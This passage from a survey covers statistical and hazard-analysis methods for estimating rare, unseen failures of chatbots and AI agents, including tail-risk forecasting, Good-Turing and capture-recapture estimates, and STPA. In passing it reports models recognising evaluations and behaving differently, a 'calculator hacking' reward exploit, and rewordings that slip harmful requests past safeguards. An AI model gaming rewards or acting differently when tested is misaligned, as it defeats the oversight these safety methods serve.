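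Testers normally repair the faults they find, but debugging is a slow way to reach the target. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, testers had run the program for 6,380 units of time by the 40th failure, and its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th, they had run it for 74,364 units, and the estimate was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable, because the remaining faults were rarer and harder to find.

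Repairs can add faults, although models of debugging usually assume that repairs work or average out the ones that don't. Some large systems eventually stopped improving because each new repair was as likely to make them worse as better. A developer who finds one failure in 30,000 tests and retrains the guard model therefore has to start counting passed tests again from zero.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, reached a similar conclusion. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. Debugging would not make testing practical either. Extrapolating from six experimental programs, they estimated that the last fault that must be fixed in each program to reach such a target would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years to appear.

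Butler and Finelli calculated that testing takes less time for systems that make few decisions. For a program that handles one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. They doubted that this would help with aircraft controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. Testing is more promising for safeguards, because a developer can test their decisions in bulk and seldom needs a failure rate as low as one in a billion.

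Developers usually have evidence besides tests, such as a good record with earlier products, but Littlewood and Strigini show that such a record adds little. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and one had no earlier opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes that is 90%, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that the new product falls short. A good record and a long failure-free test together justify more confidence than either alone, but not nearly enough to support a claimed rate of one failure in a billion hours.

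Good test results can reduce confidence. In one of Littlewood's worked examples, more than 17,000 tests without a failure lower confidence in a system from 99.6% to 66.8%. A run that long may mean that the system is excellent, or that the person or program judging the results cannot recognise a failure. The same doubt applies when chatbot testers use another language model to decide which replies were harmful. Littlewood also found that adding a second favourable argument, such as a successful verification of the program, does not always raise confidence.

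British regulators wanted the computer-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Evidence from testing, analysis of the code and the quality of production convinced them only that it would fail no more than once in 1,000. They licensed the station after concluding that a separate, hard-wired protection system was ten times more reliable than they had thought.

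Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011) and thought it still held. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests affordable, but the doubt had shifted to whether the simulations were realistic and the results were judged correctly. They also denied having set a universal limit, such as the one failure in 10,000 demands that other writers had attributed to them. How much testers can show depends on the system and the evidence they can collect about it.

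### Whether such statistics apply to software

Daniels and Tudor object to the whole approach because the calculations assume that each run of a program has the same chance of failure, regardless of earlier runs. They argue that most software doesn't fit this assumption, because what it does depends on what it did before and on its surroundings. A program that mishandles 29 February could run perfectly from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, a total of 35,040 hours, and fail the next day. They also deny that running a million copies for an hour each is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours.

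Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on disciplined development and formal proof, and Tudor's company makes a tool for such proofs. Their best evidence is that in nearly 30 years no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software written to the main aviation standard departed from its requirements. The record is impressive, but Littlewood had pointed out in 2007 that such records become available only after years of use. Daniels and Tudor themselves describe accidents, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe.

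Their objection makes a perfect test score less reassuring. It applies to chatbots too, since earlier messages affect later replies. Ten thousand short conversations are therefore poor evidence of how a chatbot will behave in a very long one. But in one respect the coin-toss model suits chatbots better than it suits aircraft software. A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question safely one time and harmfully the next, whereas an ordinary program repeats its failure whenever exactly the same circumstances recur.

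Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. With its randomness switched off, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with randomness on, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer.

### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

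This randomness means that a tester can learn something even from a test in which nothing goes wrong. One safe answer may have had a one-in-ten chance of being harmful and another a one-in-a-million chance, and a tester who records both as passes throws that difference away. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of whom work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, use the difference to predict failures at a larger scale. Their method has four steps:

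1. Define a behaviour and estimate, for each test query, the probability *p* that the model's answer will show it. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability.
2. Turn each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). A higher probability gives a higher score, and the scores spread out in a way that makes the next step possible.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share *S* of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*.
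4. Extend the line to the point where *S* is 1/*n*, read off the score there and convert it back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of *n* queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. The theory does not guarantee that the line will fit here, but Jones and colleagues give an intuitive argument that it should and check it against data.

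Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer tests 1,000 queries. On the line, the riskiest query in a hundred has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion, of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in a thousand has a probability of 10⁻⁶, or 1 in a million. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 0.6. The forecast is therefore 10^(−3.6), about 1 in 4,000, for the riskiest of 10,000 queries, and 10^(−2.16), about 1 in 145, for the riskiest of 100,000. The developer now has reason to expect a query with an appreciable chance of producing the behaviour, even though none of the test queries had one.

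Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 computer-written queries for each. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one particular sentence that contained the information, not of harmful answers in general. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time.

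Some of the forecasts were far off. The average error across all sizes was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. A developer could treat a high forecast as a warning but should not clear a system because its forecast is low.

The experiments used Claude 3 and 3.5 models from 2024, which are several generations old. They also covered only as many queries as the researchers could test directly, so that they could check the forecasts, whereas popular chatbots answer billions of queries.

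For failures that nobody has observed, the method's most important restriction is that step 1 requires someone to name the behaviour in advance. The method could have forecast how often Tessa would recommend a calorie target or praise a user who planned not to eat, but only if someone had first defined those replies as failures. A broad definition such as "any harmful reply" helps only if the person or model judging the replies recognises the harm.

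Later work estimates the individual probabilities from fewer answers. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, then collect its answers. They weight each harmful answer to correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a given answer, that answer counts as a thousandth. With 500 answers they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many answers to match this. The technique requires access to a model's internal workings, and they tried it only on fairly small open models.

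Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. They had another model reword each question 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the most effective rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19%. A safe result for one wording is therefore weak evidence that another wording is safe. They could still forecast the highest risks among queries they had set aside. But they split the reworded questions at random, so versions of the same question probably appeared in both sets, which would make forecasting easier than it would be for entirely new questions.

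Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their internals. The researchers estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long reply, one in ten of those produces a very long reply, and one in ten of those produces an extreme one, the probability of an extreme reply is 1 in 1,000. At each stage the program searches near the prompts that got furthest, so it can reach rare events with as few as 200 prompts. However, the researchers measured only excessive length and, on open models, repetition. They built their prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and caution that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use.

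### Whether the tests resemble use

The rule of three, the debugging models and the forecasts all assume that the test cases come from the same mix as the cases that arise in deployment. Jones and colleagues state this as a formal assumption but do not study what happens when it is false.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method for testing an unreleased model on recent ChatGPT conversations. The researchers remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real traffic and compare the results. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

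Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Where a comparison was possible and a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test prompts, which it selects because they caused problems before, did so 54% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was not clearly more accurate than assuming every rate would match the previous model's.

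The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting flaws in the training reward that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in the tools the model can use. Other companies have the same difficulty. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in simulation. Tools that would change a customer's records return invented responses, so the bank can't learn from these tests how the agents would affect real records.

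Tests that replay real conversations can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues estimated that they could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its rate was at least about 0.003%. The rule of three gives the same figure as the upper limit on the failure rate after 100,000 conversations without a failure. Misbehaviour just below this rate could still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion replies.

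The sample also excludes business customers, users who do not let OpenAI train on their data, conversations with attached files, and "temporary" chats, which ChatGPT does not keep in the user's history. People may well choose temporary chats for the subjects on which a bad reply would hurt them most.

Even a representative sample goes out of date. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's life than they changed when the next model replaced it, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of this. They now think recent conversations may predict these rates better than a longer history. Recent conversations would still not have helped with Tessa, whose audience changed after its designers tested it.

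The bound for a perfect score assumes that cases are drawn at random, but an attacker deliberately searches for the ones the safeguard misses. If a safeguard misses 1 harmful prompt in 10,000, even an unskilled attacker who sends 10,000 independent harmful prompts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal and needs fewer attempts. A distressed user who keeps rephrasing a refused question does something similar without meaning to, and the results of Angell and colleagues suggest that an innocent rewording can be enough to get past a safeguard.

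Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Replaying real conversations helps, because the models that Williams and colleagues tested suspected a test about as rarely during replays as in real use. But OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot get these conversations because they are private. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of chats instead, the forecasts were weaker but still informative.

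## Estimating how many kinds of failure remain unseen

Jones and colleagues' forecasting method works only for a failure that someone has already named. But a developer who has collected many failures can estimate how likely the next one is to be of a new kind, and roughly how many kinds they have not yet seen.

The idea comes from ecology and codebreaking. An ecologist who has caught 1,000 butterflies may want to know how many species are still uncaught. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) traces this question to a 1943 paper by Fisher and colleagues. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2018) recounts that Alan Turing and I. J. Good faced a similar question while working on the German Enigma ciphers during the Second World War. They answered it by counting the kinds that had appeared exactly once. If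 a sample contains many of these, many more kinds probably remain unseen, but new kinds are probably rare if every kind has appeared many times.

### Missing mass and the Good-Turing estimate

The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds that have not yet appeared in a sample. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, give a small example. If the possible outcomes are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the sample is *b*, *c*, *b*, then the missing mass is the probability of *a* plus the probability of *d*. In a sample of failures, it is the chance that the next failure will be of a kind not yet seen. If *n* is the sample size and *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen once, the Good-Turing estimate is

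missing mass ≈ *f*₁/*n*

Good published the formula in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had shown him a simple justification, but Good later forgot the details.

One simple argument starts with 1,001 failure reports in random order. The last report is of a new kind if its kind appears exactly once among the 1,001. Each report is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one is new equals the expected share of reports whose kind appears once. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, states this exactly for *n* + 1 draws, where the expected share of draws whose kind appears once equals the expected missing mass after *n* draws. The practical formula uses *n* draws for both, which makes it too high on average, by at most 1/*n*.

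The argument holds however many kinds of failure there are and however common each one is, as long as the reports are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

### An example with 1,000 failure reports

Suppose a chatbot's developer has 1,000 reports of harmful replies and sorts them into 40 failure modes. Twelve modes appear once, six appear twice, and the other 22 account for the remaining 976 reports. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report shows a new mode is 12/1,000, or 1.2%, which is about one report in 83.

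The possible error in this estimate depends on what the developer assumes. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) gives a formula for the typical error that uses the expected numbers of kinds seen once and twice. Substituting the observed numbers gives an error of about 0.5 percentage points. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that the typical error for 1,000 reports can be as high as about 2.5 points, but this worst case requires slightly more kinds than reports, all equally common. Bubeck and colleagues prove a limit of about 16 points on the error, which holds with 95% confidence for every possible distribution. The developer can reasonably report 1.2%, give or take half a point, but can rule out only values above about 17% without relying on the observed pattern.

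An extension called the Good-Toulmin estimate predicts how many new modes will appear in a further batch. If the batch is *t* times the size of the original sample, the prediction is

*t* *f*₁ − *t*² *f*₂ + *t*³ *f*₃ − …

where *f*₂ is the number of kinds seen twice, and so on. For another 100 reports, *t* is 0.1 and the prediction is about 1.1 new modes. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, note that the formula can become unstable when the new batch is larger than the original sample.

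The total number of unseen modes is harder to estimate, because a given missing mass could be divided among a few modes or among thousands. The statistician Anne Chao found a minimum:

unseen modes ≥ *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) = 12²/(2 × 6) = 12

The developer should therefore expect at least 52 modes in all, and has found at most 77% of them. The formula gives roughly the true number if all modes are equally common, but some failures are usually much rarer than others, in which case the true number is higher.

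Chance can still make this estimated minimum too high. If three modes rather than six had appeared exactly twice, the formula would have given 24, and if nine had, it would have given 8. A corrected version, which *CONSIGN* (2025) uses when no kind appears exactly twice, gives 9.4 for the original numbers.

An accurate estimate of the total probability of unseen answers can leave their number very uncertain, as an example from Vipulanandan and colleagues shows. They asked a language model fifteen times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States, and its answers fell into six groups, three of which appeared once. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of all unseen answers, was 20%, close to the 21% that they took as the true value. They modelled this 21% as 21 unseen answers with a probability of 1% each, but Chao's formula gives a minimum of only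 2.25 unseen answers.

The developer may also want to know how common any single unseen mode could be. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) uses the example of young Maori women in New Zealand, who had 58 new cases of cancer in 2006. Those cases included only 37 of the 75 types in the study, but it would be wrong to conclude that the other 38 hardly ever occur in this group. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the frequency of one type chosen in advance, but not of whichever unseen type is most common, since there are many candidates. Painsky's formula gives a limit for the most common unseen type, even when the total number of types is unknown. For 1,000 failure reports, it gives 95% confidence that no unseen mode accounts for more than about 0.8% of failures, compared with 0.3% for a single mode named beforehand.

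### A share of failures, not of conversations

The 1.2% is a share of failures, so to turn it into a risk per conversation, the developer also needs to know how often the chatbot fails. If one conversation in 10,000 leads to a failure report, a new failure mode should appear about once in 830,000 conversations, compared with about once in 8,300 if one conversation in 100 does. A change that halved the rate of every failure mode would leave the share unchanged, even though users would meet new kinds of failure half as often.

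The estimate also covers only the kinds of failure that people report. The user whom Tessa praised for planning not to eat, for example, may never have complained. A kind of failure that nobody recognises will be missing from both the 1,000 reports and the next 1,000, so the Good-Turing estimate will be a poor guide to the harm even though it forecasts the reports well.

### Two test teams and the overlap between their lists

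A developer with no large collection of reports can instead compare the lists of failures found by two test teams. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture because they mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many of the next catch already have marks. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), software engineers have used it since the work of Eick and colleagues to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

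Suppose that team A finds 30 failure modes and team B finds 24, and that 18 are on both lists. Team B found 18 of team A's 30 modes, or 60%. If team B is equally good at finding the modes that team A missed, its 24 modes are 60% of the total, which must be 40. The teams found 36 different modes between them, so about four remain. A common correction for small numbers, Chapman's formula, gives almost the same total:

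(30 + 1)(24 + 1)/(18 + 1) − 1 ≈ 39.8

This calculation fails if both teams look in the same places. Suppose there are 40 more modes that neither team would ever think to try. The lists and their overlap would be the same, so the estimate would still be four unseen modes, although the true number would be 44. Shared blind spots are likely whether the testers are people, like the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment, or language models.

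The estimate can also be too high. If the teams divide the work, with one testing medical questions and the other legal ones, their lists will hardly overlap. With only six modes in common, lists of the same length would imply a total of 120. The paper on the Lean formalization describes a similar case, in which researchers compared two ways of finding citations within a document, by label and by name. Since an author usually cites by one or the other, the overlap was small and the estimated total was too large. The estimate will also be too high if the teams describe the same failure differently and the match is missed.

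*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method where the true total was known. It used two activity logs and a record of the system's final state to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log. In a live test where log components were shut down and restarted, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, after 23 runs with integrity problems were excluded. With only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. The final-state record probably helped because it came from a different kind of source and could catch actions that the activity logs lost together.

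Theodoro also simulated cases where the assumptions failed. When the logs were a fifth more likely to lose the actions that the final-state record could not show, the interval contained the true number only about 19% of the time. It was barely wider than before, so an auditor could not have told from the result that anything was wrong. A third list allows some checks for dependence between pairs of lists, but the calculation still needs an assumption about all three together that can't be tested with the data. Developers who apply capture-recapture to test teams' findings therefore have to judge from how the teams work whether they are likely to miss different failures.

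### Species discovery in software testing

Within testing, these methods are most developed for fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs for another program and records which ones make it crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes treating each input as an animal and each distinct behaviour as a species. In the main example, a species is a path through the program's code together with whether the program crashes. New kinds of crash are then among the undiscovered species, so the chance that the next input will cause one is at most the missing mass.

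Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on an image-processing library for a week and found thousands of paths but no crashes. The estimated totals below come from Chao's formula.

| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated missing mass | Estimated total paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | 6,370 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,100 | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | about 5,200 |
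| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | not given | not given | not given | 5,408 |

Without these estimates, a tester might go by the time since the last new path, but Böhme found that this measure could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds. The Good-Turing estimate was much steadier, and its fall between 12 and 24 hours was a reasonable sign that the fuzzer was running out of new paths. Chao's estimate of the total number of paths, which is supposed to be a minimum, was less reliable. After 12 hours, it was almost 1,000 paths above the total estimated at the end of the week. After 24 hours, it was below the number of paths the fuzzer eventually found, which is consistent with a minimum.

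The missing mass is only a loose upper limit on the risk of a crash. If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of about 0.02 in a million after 24 hours without a crash, about 30 times lower than the missing mass. Counting paths is more useful for deciding whether further testing is likely to find anything new.

AFL's inputs are not independent, however, because it uses the interesting ones it finds to generate others. Most forecasts of how much of the program's code the fuzzer would reach were within one percentage point. The worst error, which Böhme blames on this dependence, was missing a jump of about 12 points between the tenth and fifteenth minutes. Across six programs and a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimates improved as the number of inputs grew. But according to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), Böhme and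 colleagues later showed that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk for fuzzers that learn as they go. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes testing the estimators on artificial programs for which the right answer is known.

Böhme points out that even a perfect estimate would apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. The missing mass excludes any path that the available mutations cannot reach. The same limit applies to a red team that writes only in English, or that always plays a user who asks for something harmful.

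### Little use so far in red teaming of language models

Little published work applies these estimators to the failure modes that red teams find in language models. The closest example may be one Theodoro mentions, in which researchers used capture-recapture to estimate how complete a language model's security audit was. They treated each of several angles of inspection as a separate team. Theodoro also mentions an attempt to count labelling errors with several language-model judges. The resulting intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

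Other researchers have applied these estimators to the output and knowledge of language models. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how much knowledge a model has that has not yet appeared in its output, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the Good-Turing estimate in its theory of why models produce made-up facts.

Red-teaming papers usually report other measures. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how many vulnerabilities are found per unit of time, how many of six categories they cover and how much they differ from known attacks. A red-teaming system could do well on all three and still leave most failure modes undiscovered, because the six categories were fixed in advance.

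*ProbeLLM* (2026) groups the failures it finds into clusters. Models with higher error rates had more clusters (a correlation of 0.864), and the paper presents this as evidence that they fail in more diverse ways. But if each model answers a similar number of questions, models with more errors also produce larger samples of failures, and larger samples contain more kinds even when the underlying diversity is the same. Ecologists deal with this by comparing samples of equal size.

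*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) assumes that, within one field of use, the number of named failure modes grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of failures. It acknowledges that nobody has yet done the obvious test, counting the modes in samples of different sizes. If growth is exactly logarithmic, every doubling of the reports adds the same number of modes indefinitely, about eight at the 1.2% rate in the example. Chao's minimum of 12 would still be true, but the developer would be wrong to think that the list was three-quarters complete.

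Red teams could also use the estimates to decide where to search next. Bubeck and colleagues studied how to find as many interesting cases as possible when drawing from several sources. Their method estimates the missing mass of each source, adds an allowance for uncertainty and draws from the source with the highest total. It worked well in their simulations even when the sources overlapped, although their proofs assume that they don't. Bubeck and colleagues had power-grid failures in mind, but the sources could be different red-teaming methods.

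### What counts as one failure mode

All these estimates depend on how broadly the developer defines a failure mode, and so did the question of whether Tessa's calorie targets were a new failure. The invented numbers below show how much the choice matters for the 1,000 reports:

| Way of sorting the same 1,000 reports | Modes | Seen once | Seen twice | New modes among further failures | Minimum number unseen |
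|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad ("diet advice") | 15 | 2 | 2 | 0.2% | 1 |
| Original | 40 | 12 | 6 | 1.2% | 12 |
| Narrow ("calorie target given to a user who mentioned fasting") | 200 | 90 | 30 | 9.0% | 135 |

The missing mass could range from zero, if the developer put every report into a single mode called "harmful reply", to 100%, if every report were its own mode. Researchers face this problem wherever they borrow the method. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies it to music, calls the choice of what to treat as a species a crucial step.

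No way of sorting failures into modes is correct for every purpose, but one sensible rule is to put two failures in the same mode if the same repair would prevent both. The developer should choose the rule before counting, since merging categories afterwards could produce a reassuring figure. Publishing estimates for both a broader and a narrower way of sorting would also help.

Sorting errors can also inflate the estimate, because a misfiled report can look like a new failure mode. If a language model sorts the 1,000 reports and wrongly gives 1% of them a separate mode each, it adds ten modes seen once, and the estimated missing mass rises from 1.2% to 2.2%.

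### Where the reports come from

Failure reports are rarely independent draws from a fixed distribution, since attackers adapt and both the system and its users change. The way people collect reports also distorts the estimate of missing mass. A news story about one failure may prompt hundreds of similar reports, which lower the estimate without making the list of known failures more complete. A red team that moves on as soon as it finds a new failure will record many modes only once, which raises the estimate. If a team discards duplicates, as many bug trackers encourage, every mode appears once and the estimated missing mass is 100%.

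Automated red teams that adapt to what they find have the same difficulty as AFL. *CART* (2026) describes a system that runs more tests in areas where it keeps finding useful variants, and warns that the share of tests for each risk is not an estimate of how common that risk is in real use. A developer could reduce the problem by reserving part of its testing for randomly chosen conversations and calculating the missing mass from those alone. Failures would be much rarer in such a sample, and when there are few, adding or removing a single report can change the estimate a great deal. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns that using this estimate alone to decide when to stop a search may end it too early.

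### How severe the unseen failures might be

The Good-Turing estimate treats all new modes alike, so a new way of misspelling a helpline's name counts as much as a new way of encouraging self-harm. Bubeck and colleagues partly address this with a version that counts only the kinds the investigator considers interesting. If one of the developer's twelve one-off modes was severe, an estimated 0.1% of further failures will be of a new and severe kind. The typical error is about as large as the estimate.

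If none of the twelve was severe, the estimate is zero, which is poor evidence of safety. A severe failure mode that accounts for one failure in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from 1,000 reports. And if the developer concludes that a dozen modes are still missing, the calculation doesn't show what they are, so the developer can't use it to write tests for them.

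## Mapping possible failures before they happen

Developers can use hazard analysis to identify failure modes they have not yet observed. Engineers use this method for aircraft and power stations, where they cannot wait for accidents to reveal the dangers. They start from the harm they want to prevent and work backwards through the system to find the ways that harm could happen. This requires a description of the system but no record of past incidents.

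### Working backwards from a loss

Many methods of hazard analysis cover the ways each part of a system might break. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also covers accidents in which nothing breaks. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example involving rental cars and ferries that all worked as designed. A car-rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

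An analyst who uses STPA takes four steps:

1. **Define the purpose.** The analyst lists losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned cannot accept, such as a death or a leak of private information. Next come hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint that the system must satisfy.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who or what controls what, including people and organisations. It contains the commands that each controller can give and the feedback it receives. Each controller also has a process model, meaning its picture of the thing it controls, and that picture can be wrong.
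3. **Find unsafe control actions.** For every command, the analyst asks when it would create a hazard if the controller failed to give it, gave it, gave it too early, too late or out of order, or stopped it too soon or kept it up too long.
4. **Write loss scenarios.** The analyst asks why a controller would act unsafely. Its rules may be bad, its process model wrong or its feedback missing. A correct command may also fail to take effect.

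A landing in Moscow in 2012 shows how a wrong process model can cause an accident. A Tupolev airliner landing in a crosswind touched down so softly that the switches sensing weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the ground, would not deploy. Assuming the reversers had deployed, the pilots increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated instead and hit a highway embankment.

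Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". The claim is plausible for the types, because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But a command is unsafe only in particular circumstances, and the analyst still has to think of those.

### A support chatbot with a safety layer

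Consider a chatbot for people worried about their eating, with a safety layer like the one Reddy and Reddy designed. The possible losses are that a user's health gets worse or that a user gives up on seeking help. The hazards are that a user reads a reply that encourages harmful behaviour, that a user in danger gets no timely human help, or that a user who discloses a problem is turned away.

In the control structure, a charity sets the rules and a developer turns them into prompts and thresholds. The safety layer passes, blocks or escalates messages, and staff take over the conversations it escalates. The layer's feedback is what users type. The staff's feedback is mostly the layer's alerts, so they learn little about users it fails to flag. Steps 3 and 4 then produce scenarios such as these:

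| Type of unsafe control action | What the layer does | Loss scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Fails to escalate when a user is in danger | The user mentions skipped meals, dizziness and a fainting spell in three separate messages. The layer scores each message alone, and none reaches the threshold. |
| Given | Blocks a message in which a user admits to purging | The layer mistakes the admission for a request. The user takes the stock refusal as a rebuke and never raises the subject again. |
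| Given at the wrong time | Escalates at night, when no staff are on duty | The chatbot promises that someone will be in touch soon, so the user waits instead of ringing a crisis line. |
| Stopped too soon | Leaves its crisis mode while the danger continues | The user writes "sorry, I'm fine now", and the layer treats this as recovery. |

In a fifth scenario, a correct command has no effect. The output judge rejects a harmful draft, but the app displays text as the model writes it, so the user has already read the draft. This could easily happen with the cheaper version of Reddy and Reddy's design, because the verdict comes after the answer. To prevent this, the app would have to hold back the whole answer until the verdict arrived, and a test that scores finished responses would not show whether it did.

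The public record of Tessa mostly concerns the content of single replies and includes none of the five failures. The developer can write each one as a constraint and then turn it into a test. For example, the layer must not promise human contact unless someone is on duty, and testers can check this by triggering an alert at three in the morning. Only the blocked admission would fit into a test set of single prompts like Reddy and Reddy's.

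### STPA applied to AI systems

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. In its example, an agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar. When the user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease overlaps with a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. Nobody attacks the system, and the calendar and email tools both work.

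A developer could have another language model check outgoing emails for sensitive details. But Doshi et al. point out that the developer would first have to anticipate the problem, and the checking model could still miss it. They find such problems by asking what matters to each person the agent affects. The user values privacy, and the user's colleagues value prompt notice of changes. The opposite of each value is a loss, and avoiding one loss can make the other more likely, because the agent has to send an email but leave out the sensitive details.

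They then turn the resulting requirements into rules that separate software can enforce, such as a ban on sending people private information they aren't allowed to see. They use a program called Alloy to search every sequence of steps, up to a fixed length, in a simplified model of the system. Alloy quickly finds leaks when the rules are left out and none when they are included. This is stronger evidence than a test result, but it applies to a model of the agent, not yet to a working one, and it depends on each tool labelling its data correctly.

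The main practical difficulty with STPA is the size of the analysis. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) tried it on a ChatGPT-based assistant that recommends hiking trails. With help from GPT-4o, they listed 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The model worked through all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. Some hazards were obvious, but the researchers say they would not have thought of others, such as sending walkers into ecologically sensitive areas.

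They merged the 1,159 hazards into 50, which is still far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend, and designed controls for only three. They acknowledge that the analysis quickly became unmanageable. Making hazards easier to generate therefore shifts the work to choosing among them. Different language models may also miss the same hazards.

The later steps exposed a flaw in Hong and colleagues' first design. They had added a dashboard for monitoring the assistant, but nothing ensured that anyone looked at it or kept looking after too many false alarms. Other applications also find hazards outside the model. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* considers doctors who rely too heavily on a diagnostic system or are misled by its explanations. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs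 safety analysis, and identifies the danger that the tool emails a report with unresolved errors.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

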